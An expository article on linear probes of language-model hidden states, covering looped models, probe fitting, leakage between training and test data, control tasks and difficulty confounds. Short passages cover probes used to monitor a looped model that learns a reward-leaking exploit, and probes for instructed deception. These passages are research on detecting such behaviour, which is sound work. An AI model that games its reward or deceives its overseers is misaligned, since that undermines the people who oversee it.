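# Linear probes as a measure of what a language model knows, and why their accuracy can fall as computation deepens

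## Hidden states, probes and models that repeat their layers

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal numbers to find out what information those numbers hold. They often treat the probe's accuracy as a measure of what the model knows. In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) reported a result that challenges this interpretation. When they made a model repeat its computation more times, a probe gradually became worse at judging answers, while the model's own judgments in words improved. This raises the question of which of the two, if either, measures what the model knows.

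### From tokens to output scores

A language model works on tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of usually a few thousand numbers learned in training. These lists pass through a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers that have the same structure but normally have separate weights.

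Each layer makes two additions to the list of numbers at each position in the text. An attention step gathers information from that position and the earlier ones, and adds the result. A feed-forward step works on the one position alone and adds its own result. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set this out in full; in short form, with h(ℓ) for the numbers at one position after layer ℓ,

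h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update.

The vector h(ℓ) is the token's **hidden state** at layer ℓ. It starts as the token's embedding and gradually incorporates context. Keller and Eisenmann use the example of "bat", whose vector may start with features of both the animal and the sport, and may lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

Layers only add to the hidden state, so it is always the original embedding plus the sum of every update so far. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the parts of a transformer pass information to one another across layers and positions only through this running sum. A later layer can still cancel what an earlier one added, because updates can have any sign.

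After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by one more matrix, which holds a set of weights for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one output score (a "logit") per possible next token, or 49,152 scores in the Ouro models described below. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The model uses only the hidden state at the last position to predict the next token. That position is also the only one whose attention reaches the whole input, so *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats it as the natural place to look for any computation that depends on all of the text.

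### The linear probe and its score

A probe is a separate classifier, trained after the original model's training is over. In the framework described in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the original model stays unchanged. The researcher runs it on a set of labelled texts, such as solutions to mathematics problems marked correct or incorrect, and saves the hidden states from a chosen layer. The researcher then trains the classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. Belinkov traces the idea to work on word vectors in 2015. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio applied it to the layers of image models a year later.

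A **linear probe** is the plainest version. It computes

score = w·h + b, and probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

Here w·h multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the products. The constant b shifts this sum to give the score, and the second formula, the logistic function, converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1. For example, a hidden state of (2, −1, 0.5) with weights (0.8, 0.3, −1) and b = 0.1 has a score of 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.9 and a probability of about 0.71. A hidden state in Ouro has 2,048 numbers, so a probe on it has 2,048 weights and one constant to fit.

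One can evaluate a probe by plain accuracy, counting a positive score as "correct" and a negative one as "incorrect". Many studies instead use **AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three correct answers get scores of 2.0, 0.9 and −0.3, and three incorrect ones get 0.4, −1.2 and −2.0. The correct answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer (the exception is −0.3 against 0.4), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Plain accuracy is 4/6, or about 0.67.

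Adding 5 to all six scores makes them all positive, so the classifier labels everything "correct" and accuracy drops to 3 out of 6. The AUROC is still 0.89 because the order has not changed. Since the two measures can give very different results for the same scores, a comparison between a probe and a model's answers has to use the same measure for both.

A label is **readable** from a layer when a stated kind of probe can predict it well from that layer on texts the probe has not seen. A linear probe can fail even when the hidden state fully determines the label. For example, if the label is "correct" exactly when two of the numbers in the hidden state have the same sign, no weighted sum of those two numbers will recover it. The weakest notion of representation in *Use and usability* (2026) requires only that a state carry information about something, whether or not anything can use it. By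 that standard, information can be present without being linearly readable.

### Three senses of "the model knows"

Suppose a probe predicts with high accuracy, from a model's hidden states, whether a piece of reasoning is valid. Saying that the model knows whether the reasoning is valid could mean at least three things, and in practice some can be true of a model when others are false.

Saying that a model "knows" a verdict could mean that the verdict is readable from its hidden states. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) say that a model "knows" something at a given layer to the degree that a linear observer can predict it from the hidden state there, and "expresses" it to the degree that the model's answer predicts it.

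Their main example shows a large gap between a model's answers and what a probe can detect in its hidden states. They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. The conclusion followed in half of the cases, but the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.96 on logical structures that were absent from the probe's training data.

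The remaining sense concerns whether the model's later computation depends on the information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes a criterion of this kind from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, which requires that the system use the information in its activations to perform the task. A probe cannot establish this. Belinkov points out that the researcher trains the model and the probe in separate steps, so the probe's success shows that the hidden states correlate with a property, not that the property plays any part in the model's predictions. Testing that requires an intervention, such as removing the information from the hidden state and checking whether the output changes. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) reports a probe that predicts from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning on logic puzzles whether the final answer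 will be correct, with an AUROC of 0.758, but makes no claim about whether the model itself uses that signal.

Readability and expression are closely related. When a model must answer YES or NO in one word, its answer depends on the difference between the two words' output scores, called the **answer margin**. Each output score is a weighted sum of the final hidden state. Villuri and colleagues point out that the margin is therefore also a weighted sum, with weights equal to the difference between the output weights for YES and for NO. Asking the model thus amounts to applying a linear probe whose weights were not fitted to that question.

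Some probe on that same final state must therefore do at least as well as the model's answer, since it could copy those weights. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that the best possible probe, over all layers, cannot be worse than the best possible stated verdict. This makes their own result puzzling. However, the guarantee covers only the best possible probe. Any actual experiment trains one probe at one layer on a limited number of examples, often using hidden states from before the question "is this correct?" appears in the input.

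### Looped models: Ouro and Huginn

A **looped model** is a transformer that applies the same block of layers several times to each token before predicting the next one. Each pass through the block is a **loop** (some papers call it a recurrence, iteration or step). Developers like this design because it adds depth without adding weights. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary transformers with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks.

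The Ouro models repeat their entire stack of layers, 24 in the smaller model and 48 in the larger. They loop through the stack four times per token, feeding the state from the last layer back into the first to start each new loop. Ouro can turn its state into next-token scores after any loop. Training minimises a weighted average of the prediction errors from every loop, with an extra term that stops the weight from concentrating on the last one. Training therefore directly pushes even the state at the end of loop 1 to support a prediction.

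The weights in that average come from an "exit gate", which estimates at each loop whether the model should stop. The gate passes a weighted sum of the hidden state's values through a logistic function, so it has the same form as a linear probe. Unlike a probe, it is trained with the model during pre-training, which helps shape the hidden states it takes as input, and the model can use its output to stop early.

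Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn on a different plan. It has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight distinct layers. Two input layers turn the prompt into vectors e. A core of four layers then repeats, and two output layers turn the final state into a prediction. With R for the core and r for the number of loops:

s(0) = random noise

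s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), for i = 1, 2, …, r

The core receives the prompt vectors e again on every loop. Geiping and colleagues argue that without this, the result would depend only on the starting state and the process would not be stable. During training, they drew the number of loops at random with a mean of 32. Most draws were somewhat lower, and a few were much higher. They calculated the training error only from the prediction after the last loop. At 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

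Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, call Ouro's type a carry loop, because the prompt enters once and afterwards remains only in the state carried from loop to loop. They call Huginn's type a re-read loop, because the prompt enters again on every loop. They tested both types by adding random noise to the starting state at the last prompt position. Noise four times the size of the state reduced every carry model to broken or unrelated text, while noise fifty times its size left the re-read models largely unaffected. This matters for probes because prompt information that fades from Ouro's states is not supplied again on the next loop, whereas Huginn receives a fresh copy.

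A model's **trained depth** is the number of loops it ran during training, and running more loops than that is extrapolation. The figures below are from Olszowiec and colleagues, except the last column, which is calculated from the others.

| Model | Loop type | Layers in the block | Layers outside it | Trained depth | Layers per token at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | carry | 24 | 0 | 4 | 96 |
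| Ouro-2.6B | carry | 48 | 0 | 4 | 192 |
| LoopUS-1.7B | carry | 25 | 3 | up to 20 | up to 503 |
| Huginn (3.5B) | re-read | 4 | 4 | random, mean 32 | 132 |
| Rec-OLMo | re-read | 6 | 8 | random, mean 16 | 104 |
| Parcae-1.3B | re-read | 8 | 16 | random, mean 8 | 80 |

Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight loops, but ran into spikes in the training error and cut the number to four after the first 3 trillion of 7.7 trillion tokens. The finished models work best at or near four loops. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 1.4B model scores 41% after one loop, 60% after two, 67% after four and 64% after eight. The version of the 2.6B model tuned for reasoning falls much more on olympiad problems, from 76% at four loops to 39% at eight. A drop in probe accuracy beyond loop 4 may therefore reflect a general decline in the model's performance, and needs to be distinguished from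 a drop within the trained range.

In an ordinary transformer, layer 30 has different weights from layer 20, so if a probe does worse at layer 30, it is hard to tell whether the information has faded or the layer keeps it in another form for a different purpose. A looped model avoids this difference in weights, because one can read the same layer 20 on loop 1 and again on loop 4. Ouro-2.6B has 48 layers and runs them four times, which gives 192 hidden states per token. Kirin trains a probe on one loop and applies it unchanged on another to test whether the information keeps its form as the computation goes on.

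The model's own output weights are also easier to apply in a looped model. In an ordinary transformer they fit only the last layer, so using them on a middle layer is an approximation. In a looped model, as Olszowiec and colleagues note, every loop ends at the same point in the network as the final loop, so researchers can compute the model's prediction after each loop and compare it with a probe's result there. The comparison is still imperfect because the same weights receive a different input on each loop. Kirin trained the same kind of probe on an ordinary 40-layer transformer, where it also worked but was less accurate, so information can be readable without looping.

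## How a probe is trained and scored

A probe's accuracy depends on many choices, many of which can change it by several points. Belinkov writes the score as a function of the probe, the labelled data used to train and test it, the original model, and that model's training data. A figure such as "80% accurate" therefore describes the whole procedure, not just a hidden state.

### Examples, tokens and layers

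Training a probe starts with labelled texts. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, to test whether models distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Each question comes with both kinds of answer, so a probe cannot succeed merely by recognising a topic or a hard question. The dataset supplied these answers, but in practice a probe would more often have to classify text that the model had written itself.

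Labels for a model's own answers are harder to get right. Kirin sampled solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a limit of 224 new tokens, and 60.6% were labeled correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the solutions that gave a readable answer were correct. Many of the solutions originally labeled incorrect had therefore been cut off by the token limit, and a probe trained on those labels would partly learn to predict length.

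The subject matter also affects the score. In *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 80% and 83% on two sets of facts from the model's training data, but 61% and 64% on two sets about later events. Part of this gap may exist because the researchers had removed every question about later events that any of three OLMo models could answer in open-ended form.

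Next, the researcher runs the unchanged model on each text and saves the hidden states. Software often cuts long texts to a fixed number of tokens, and which end it cuts can affect the measured accuracy. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes probes trained on a version of Ouro-2.6B to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. The two texts in a pair differ only in the final reply. An earlier version of the paper kept only the first 384 tokens of each text, which made the two inputs identical in 649 of 8,000 test pairs. The probe gave each of these pairs a score of exactly zero, which was counted as an error. The reported accuracy was 56.5%, but it was 61.5% when these pairs were excluded. Keeping the end of the text instead of the beginning solves the problem.

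Each layer produces one hidden state per token, but the probe needs a single vector. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) uses the hidden state of the last prompt token, which can draw on the whole input and is unaffected by later output. For true and false statements, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses the hidden state at the full stop. At the last word, the hidden state sometimes mainly reflected the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. Kirin averages over tokens, which uses more of the text but can dilute a signal that appears at only one position.

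*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) joins the states from three positions into 10,752 numbers and reduces them to 128 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. At one layer, those 128 directions accounted for 52.7% of the variation. PCA ignores the labels, so the discarded part could include information the probe needed.

Researchers must also choose which layer to probe. They commonly fit a probe at each of many layers and report the best accuracy, which can be inflated unless they choose the layer without using the test data.

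### Standardising and fitting

Some numbers in a hidden state vary far more than others, so many researchers standardise them before training the probe. They subtract each number's mean over the training texts and divide by its standard deviation. *Excess Separability* (2026) computes both from the training texts only, to keep information about the test texts out of the procedure.

For the linear probe described earlier, the standard fitting method is logistic regression. With y = 1 for a correct answer, y = 0 for an incorrect one, and p for the probe's probability, it finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

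−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The sum runs over the training texts and grows quickly when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label. The last term, L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the penalty, a probe on Ouro's 2,048-number states could almost always reproduce the labels of up to 2,049 training texts perfectly, even if those labels were random. The numbers are standardised because the penalty treats all weights alike, and a number that varies little would otherwise need a large, heavily penalised weight to have any effect.

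The fitting must also run until it converges. An outside reviewer of Kirin's preference paper found that three of four probe fits had stopped at an iteration limit, so their results depended on how many processor threads the computer used.

Cho and colleagues found that giving a probe more inputs can lower its score. They compressed the hidden states into the few directions most closely related to the labels. On GPT-2, the AUROC was 0.76 with three directions and 0.62 with 32. The larger set included the smaller one, so no information was lost, but the probe had more noise to fit with the same number of labels. A fall in probe accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a hidden state has lost information.

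### Other linear probes and the tuned lens

The **mass-mean probe** needs no iterative fitting. It takes the average hidden state of the positive examples, μ⁺, and of the negative ones, μ⁻, and uses the difference as its weights:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and score = θ·h.

Marks and Tegmark proposed using the difference in means because logistic regression can give a misleading direction. When the directions for truth and some other feature are not perpendicular, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other feature, which helps it classify. If the other feature is equally common among true and false statements, it cancels out of the difference in means.

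For test data drawn from the same source as the training data, they add a correction that restores the helpful tilt: score = θ·Σ⁻¹h, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states within each class. Cho and colleagues found that the choice of method made little difference, since classifying the compressed states by distance to the two class means came within 0.02 AUROC of a trained probe.

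A **ranking probe** compares two candidate answers, A and B, to the same question:

s(A, B) = w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B.

A positive score selects A. Swapping the candidates only reverses the sign, so the probe selects the same answer in either order. Adding a constant would break this symmetry by favouring whichever answer came first. As the right-hand side shows, the probe scores each answer separately and subtracts one score from the other. Kirin points out that it therefore cannot represent a preference that exists only in the comparison, as in rock-paper-scissors.

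The **tuned lens** predicts the model's own final output instead of a label. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's output weights W directly to a middle layer, after the usual rescaling (LayerNorm). This often works badly because middle layers can represent the same features differently from the last one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, add a learned matrix A and a vector b for each layer ℓ:

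logit lens: output scores = LayerNorm(h)·W

tuned lens: output scores = LayerNorm(A(ℓ)h + b(ℓ))·W

Training adjusts A and b, with W fixed, to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's next-token probabilities and the model's final ones. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The training uses no labels for truth, so if the model gives a wrong answer high probability, a perfect tuned lens will too. The lens can also estimate what the answer margin would be if the model answered from that layer.

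The tuned lens is also much larger than an ordinary probe. For a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, its matrix A has about 4.2 million weights. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) reports that such maps, when fitted to several components of every layer, together approach half the size of the model under study.

### Keeping related texts together

A researcher scores a probe by testing it on texts that were not used to train it. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn, using a probe trained on the other four. All answers to the same question have to stay in the same part because their hidden states are similar. Otherwise, the probe can detect which question a test answer belongs to and give it the label it learned for the other answers.

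Kirin found this error in the first version of the preference paper. Each pair of replies produced two rows of data with opposite labels: the difference Δ between their hidden states, and its negative, −Δ. A random split by row often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Since w·(−Δ) = −(w·Δ), any probe that had fitted the training row automatically got the test row right. The reported accuracy was 84.5%, but it fell to 61.5% after Kirin split the data by pair and kept the end of each text.

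The same leak lowered the score of another probe, which labelled single replies as preferred or rejected. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply from the pair was in the training data with the opposite label. The probe tended to repeat that label and scored 21.75%, far below chance. With the data split by pair, it scored 54.9%. Kirin recommends checking that no pair appears in both the training and test data.

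Such overlaps can be hard to spot. In Kirin's study of reasoning, 195 mathematics items shared identifiers with other items and ended up on both sides of the split. A ranking probe scored 0.669 on that split and 0.627 on a split without those items.

The preference paper's other early error was **position bias**. Its strongest result came from a small nonlinear network that took in both replies. Kirin had trained the network with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. In a rerun of that test, the network scored 94.9%, but its score fell to 19.2% when the preferred reply came second. It chose the first reply in both orders for 75.8% of pairs.

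To remove the bias, Kirin scored every pair in both orders and split the score into two parts. With c for the preferred reply and r for the rejected one:

content part = ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order part = ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

If the network gives 2.0 with the preferred reply first and 0.5 with it second, the content part is 0.75 and the order part is 1.25. The network was right in 64.7% of pairs when judged on the content part alone.

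The bias had also created a false peak in accuracy. With the preferred reply always first, accuracy rose from 83.0% after one pass through the training data to 94.9% after two, then fell to 63.0% after five, because the network's preference for the first position grew and then vanished. The accuracy of the content part went from 63.7% to 65.3%, with no peak. The first version of the paper had attributed the false peak to the training schedule.

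### Choosing a layer without using the test set

If a researcher tests probes on 48 layers and reports only the best accuracy, that figure will tend to be too high because the best score is partly due to chance. Suppose that the probe on every layer has a true accuracy of 80% and the test set has 200 answers. Each measured accuracy would typically differ from 80% by about 3 percentage points. If the probes' errors were independent, the best of the 48 would score about 86% on average. In practice, probes on different layers tend to make errors on the same answers, which reduces the inflation.

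Nested cross-validation avoids this problem. For each test part, the researcher runs a second cross-validation within the remaining data to choose the layer and regularisation strength, then scores the chosen probe once on the test part. As *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains, the resulting score measures the performance of the whole selection procedure, not of one probe fixed in advance. A simpler option is to choose the layer by cross-validation on the training set and test the probe on separate datasets, as in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

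In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which covers models of brain recordings, not language, choosing the layer on the test data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer appeared to beat the model's output only because of this error. In another 11, the middle layer still did better when the layer was chosen without the test data.

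The effect has been smaller in language models. It was between 0.001 and 0.019 in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), and nested selection changed Cho and colleagues' scores by 0.005 on one model and 0.026 on another. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) cites experiments in which the inflation was worst in small datasets, with sample sizes in the low hundreds.

### Fitting a new probe or moving an old one

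A researcher can follow information through a model by fitting a new probe at every depth, which tests whether the label is linearly readable there. Another method is to fit a probe at one depth and apply it unchanged at others, to test whether the label is readable in the same form.

Training a new probe at each layer can give completely different results from reusing one probe across layers. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and at layer 10 the first is positive for correct answers and negative for incorrect ones. By layer 20, the second number follows this pattern and the first is random. New probes can be 100% accurate at both layers, but the layer-10 probe drops to about 50% at layer 20 because it still uses the first number.

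*Inside the Loop* (2026) trains a new probe after every layer of small looped transformers to find where each intermediate result first becomes readable. Each probe is trained on 4,000 prompts and tested on 1,000, and its score is its accuracy minus that of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trains probes for truth on an unmodified model and applies them unchanged to altered versions of it, to measure how far the representation has drifted.

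A probe trained on one layer often works at nearby layers and fails at distant ones. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), probes from layers 2–17 of a model had almost unrelated directions to probes from layers 29–59, and probes from each group predicted poorly when applied to the other group's layers. Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens usually transfers to neighbouring layers with little loss of performance. The loss was larger between layers whose hidden states had more different covariances.

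A probe can fail after a move for several reasons. The direction may have changed, or all the scores may have shifted together, which can lower plain accuracy but not the AUROC. The probe may also have been poor to begin with, if the signal was weak where the researcher fitted it. Kirin therefore moves probes both from earlier loops to later ones and from later loops to earlier ones. Success is easier to interpret. A moved probe is still a linear probe, so if it works, the label is linearly readable in the new location, even if a probe newly fitted there did badly.

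### From hidden states to a confidence interval

A small invented example, with two numbers per hidden state, shows the whole calculation. The training data contain three correct answers with states (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 0), and three incorrect ones with states (1, 2), (0, 3) and (−1, 1). The class means are (2, 1) and (0, 2), so the mass-mean weights are (2, −1). Placing the boundary halfway between the means gives

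score = 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.5.

The probe classifies all six training answers correctly. It gives a new correct answer with state (2, 1) a score of 2.5, which classifies it as correct, but it gives another correct answer with state (0, 1) a score of −1.5, which misclassifies it as incorrect.

Suppose the probe classifies 160 of 200 held-out answers correctly, each to a different question. Its accuracy p is 0.80, and the usual approximate 95% interval is

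p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.80 ± 0.055,

or about 0.74 to 0.86. This interval can hide a shortage of incorrect answers. If 190 of the 200 answers were correct, a rule that always said "correct" would be 95% accurate. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the probe's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on incorrect ones. In each row below, the probe gets 80% of both groups right.

| Correct answers in test set | Incorrect answers in test set | Balanced accuracy | Approximate 95% interval |
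|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| 180 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.71 to 0.89 |
| 190 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.93 |

The total stays at 200, but the interval becomes more than twice as wide because half of the score depends on fewer and fewer answers. AUROC has the same weakness because every pair it compares includes one incorrect answer. Kirin first measured how much hidden states improved predictions of correctness on logic puzzles, using a test set with only about 19 incorrect answers. The gain in AUROC was 0.141, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.290. On 510 new questions, the gain was 0.095, with an interval from 0.038 to 0.157.

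The formula above also assumes that the answers are independent. If the 200 answers came from 50 questions, four to each, and the probe's errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for plain accuracy would be about 1.6 times as wide, from 0.71 to 0.89. Kirin accounts for this with a bootstrap that resamples questions. Each of thousands of rounds draws as many questions as the test set has, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score on all their answers. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval.

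Even this leaves out some uncertainty, because the probe would change with different training data or folds. In one of Kirin's comparisons, the software could assign questions to folds in many equally valid ways. Across 31 of them, the estimated gain from hidden states ranged only from 0.052 to 0.064, but the interval excluded zero in just 16.

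## What besides knowledge moves probe accuracy

Even a correctly fitted and scored probe can be accurate for reasons other than what the model knows. It may have memorised its training labels, or the text may reveal the label. A probe that detects question difficulty can predict errors without detecting anything about how the model judges a particular answer. The labels may be systematically wrong, and a feature that correlates with truth in one dataset may not do so in another.

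### Memorised labels

A probe trains on many labelled examples, so it can learn a task that the model never represented. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using part-of-speech tagging, which means marking each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They probed ELMo, a two-layer language model from 2018. They also gave the probe a **control task**, in which each distinct word was randomly assigned one of the same 45 tags and kept it in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by identifying the word from the hidden state and memorising its tag. A probe's **selectivity** is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

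| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 intermediate numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear probe and the network are almost equally good at real tags, but the network also learned nearly all the meaningless ones, so its success on real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorised a great deal. Forcing it to compress its input to ten numbers reduced this memorisation somewhat and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.2 points. Dropout, a common remedy that randomly switches off inputs during training, did not reliably make the networks more selective.

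For labels such as "correct" and "incorrect", researchers often shuffle the labels among the training examples instead. This should bring the score down to chance, but it does not always. In Kirin, probes trained on shuffled labels picked the best of several candidate answers in 33% to 42% of cases, compared with 28% for guessing. Kirin did not find the reason, so it compared each real probe with its own shuffled control rather than with 28%.

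Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, objected that accuracy on a control task depends on the model's hidden states as well as on the probe. They gave random tags to the words in another dataset and trained the same logistic-regression probe twice, once on GPT-2 and once on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The probe got 48.8% of the random tags right on the trained model and 35.8% on the copy. The difference must have come from the hidden states, since nothing else had changed. Low selectivity can therefore mean that words are easy to identify from the states, not just that the probe is powerful.

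The two controls can rank methods in opposite orders. Li and colleagues also tested a method with no separate probe, in which GPT-2 itself predicts the tag after a learned prefix. Its selectivity was 19.8, against 40.8 for logistic regression, so it looks much more prone to memorising. But with random weights it got only 13.1% of the real tags right, barely more than the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, while logistic regression still reached 38.8%.

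A more basic reply comes from information theory. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, cites Pimentel and colleagues, who pointed out in 2020 that a model computes its hidden states H from the text X, so H cannot hold more information about a label Y than the text does:

I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; X).

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With enough data, a flexible enough probe could recover from the raw text anything it could recover from a hidden state, so high accuracy never shows that the model has added information. But the model can rearrange information so that a limited probe can extract it more easily. We can measure this by comparing the probe with simple predictors that use only the text.

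### Labels that the text gives away

A looped model provides an extreme example. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, a 2026 ICML paper, Fatima asked whether probes could replace monitoring written reasoning in models that do more of their reasoning inside the loop. Fatima used reinforcement learning to train a very small looped model, with 2.3 million parameters, on a task whose input could leak the reward. Linear probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 at every loop depth.

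Probes also reached 1.0 on the model before reinforcement learning and on the input embedding, which exists before any layer has run. A single yes-or-no feature recording whether the leak was present reached 0.99. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that the model represents the exploit throughout its computation, and here the loops added nothing that a monitor could use. Fatima recommends an input-embedding baseline for every study that probes a looped model at different depths. The experiment covers one tiny model and one kind of exploit, and Fatima identifies three other kinds for which depth should matter.

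The usual precaution is to keep the probe away from tokens that contain the label. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses pairs of conversations in which the instructions describe the assistant as either "honest" or "deceptive" but the assistant's reply is identical. In the example pair, the probe uses only 7 of the 56 tokens, all from the reply. Attention can still copy information about the word "deceptive" into the hidden states of later tokens, so a probe on the reply may detect the instruction rather than an intention to deceive. The paper therefore bases its conclusions on test sets from other sources.

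Garg generalises the idea of an input baseline. The **floor** is the best score that a chosen set of simple inputs allows, the **ceiling** is the best score that the full input allows, and the distance between them is the **headroom**. A probe's result is then

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A score of 0.60 recovers half the headroom when the floor is 0.50 and the ceiling is 0.70, but none when the floor is 0.60. Garg applied text-only floors to four well-known claims that language models represent geography, the state of an Othello board, truth, and their users' demographics. Some of the claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others.

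### Question difficulty

Suppose a model gets most easy questions right and most hard ones wrong. A probe that detects difficulty will then predict errors well, even if the hidden states contain no information about whether a particular answer is right beyond the question's difficulty.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, examined a common version of this problem. Test sets often combine easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training data ends. The questions the model answers correctly are then almost the same as the questions about older events, so a probe can succeed by detecting a recent year in the question. Kazei added 153 obscure questions about older facts to break this link, for a total of 784 questions, and required each probe to beat the best of four predictors that used no hidden states. The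 simplest used only the words of the question, and the one given the most information also used the question's subject area and expected difficulty.

The control removed nearly all of Qwen3-1.7B's apparent self-knowledge. The model's hidden states added 2.4 percentage points to the accuracy of predicting correct answers across all the questions and scored 2.5 points below the baseline on the obscure ones, and both differences were within the variation between folds. The same control left most of Llama 3.2 3B's apparent self-knowledge. On two other question sets, its hidden states added 21 to 25 points, and probes trained on one question set kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the most common label when Kazei moved them to another.

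Kirin's logic-puzzle probe, which had an AUROC of 0.758, faces the same objection. Each puzzle lists facts and if-then rules, and the model must decide whether a given statement follows, is ruled out or remains open. A version of Ouro-2.6B given further reinforcement learning wrote four answers to each of 599 puzzles. Kirin kept only the answers that did not state a conclusion within the 48 tokens the probe uses to predict success. It compared the probe with token confidence, the probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote.

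Hidden states added 0.243 to the AUROC. But a baseline using only two features of the puzzle, the number of reasoning steps needed and the length of the prompt, reached 0.686 without access to the model. Kirin therefore generated 1,164 new puzzles from the two hardest levels and chose the analysis before seeing the results. The new baseline included six features of each question: the prompt length, the number of reasoning steps, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct.

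| Puzzles | Baseline | Baseline alone | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain from hidden states (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 599 | Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| 1,164 | Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| 1,164 | Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

The middle row shows that moving to the new puzzles accounts for the drop from 0.243 to 0.153. The remaining drop, to 0.053, came with the question features. Kirin also repaired the combined probe, which may explain some or all of this second drop. The probe's earlier version had compressed the baseline features together with 24,576 hidden-state numbers. In an earlier experiment, this left the baseline features with about 0.01% of the weight, so the "combined" probe was in effect a hidden-state probe.

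Including the correct option made sense, even though someone predicting errors on new puzzles would not know it, because the hidden states held information about it even when the model was about to answer wrongly. On the 599 puzzles, Kirin trained a probe to predict which option an answer would choose, then applied it to 155 answers that turned out wrong. The probe selected the correct option 70% of the time and the option the model went on to give only 17% of the time. When two answers to the same puzzle chose different options, the probe did no better than chance at matching each answer to its option, so it was picking up information about the puzzle and little about the answer in progress.

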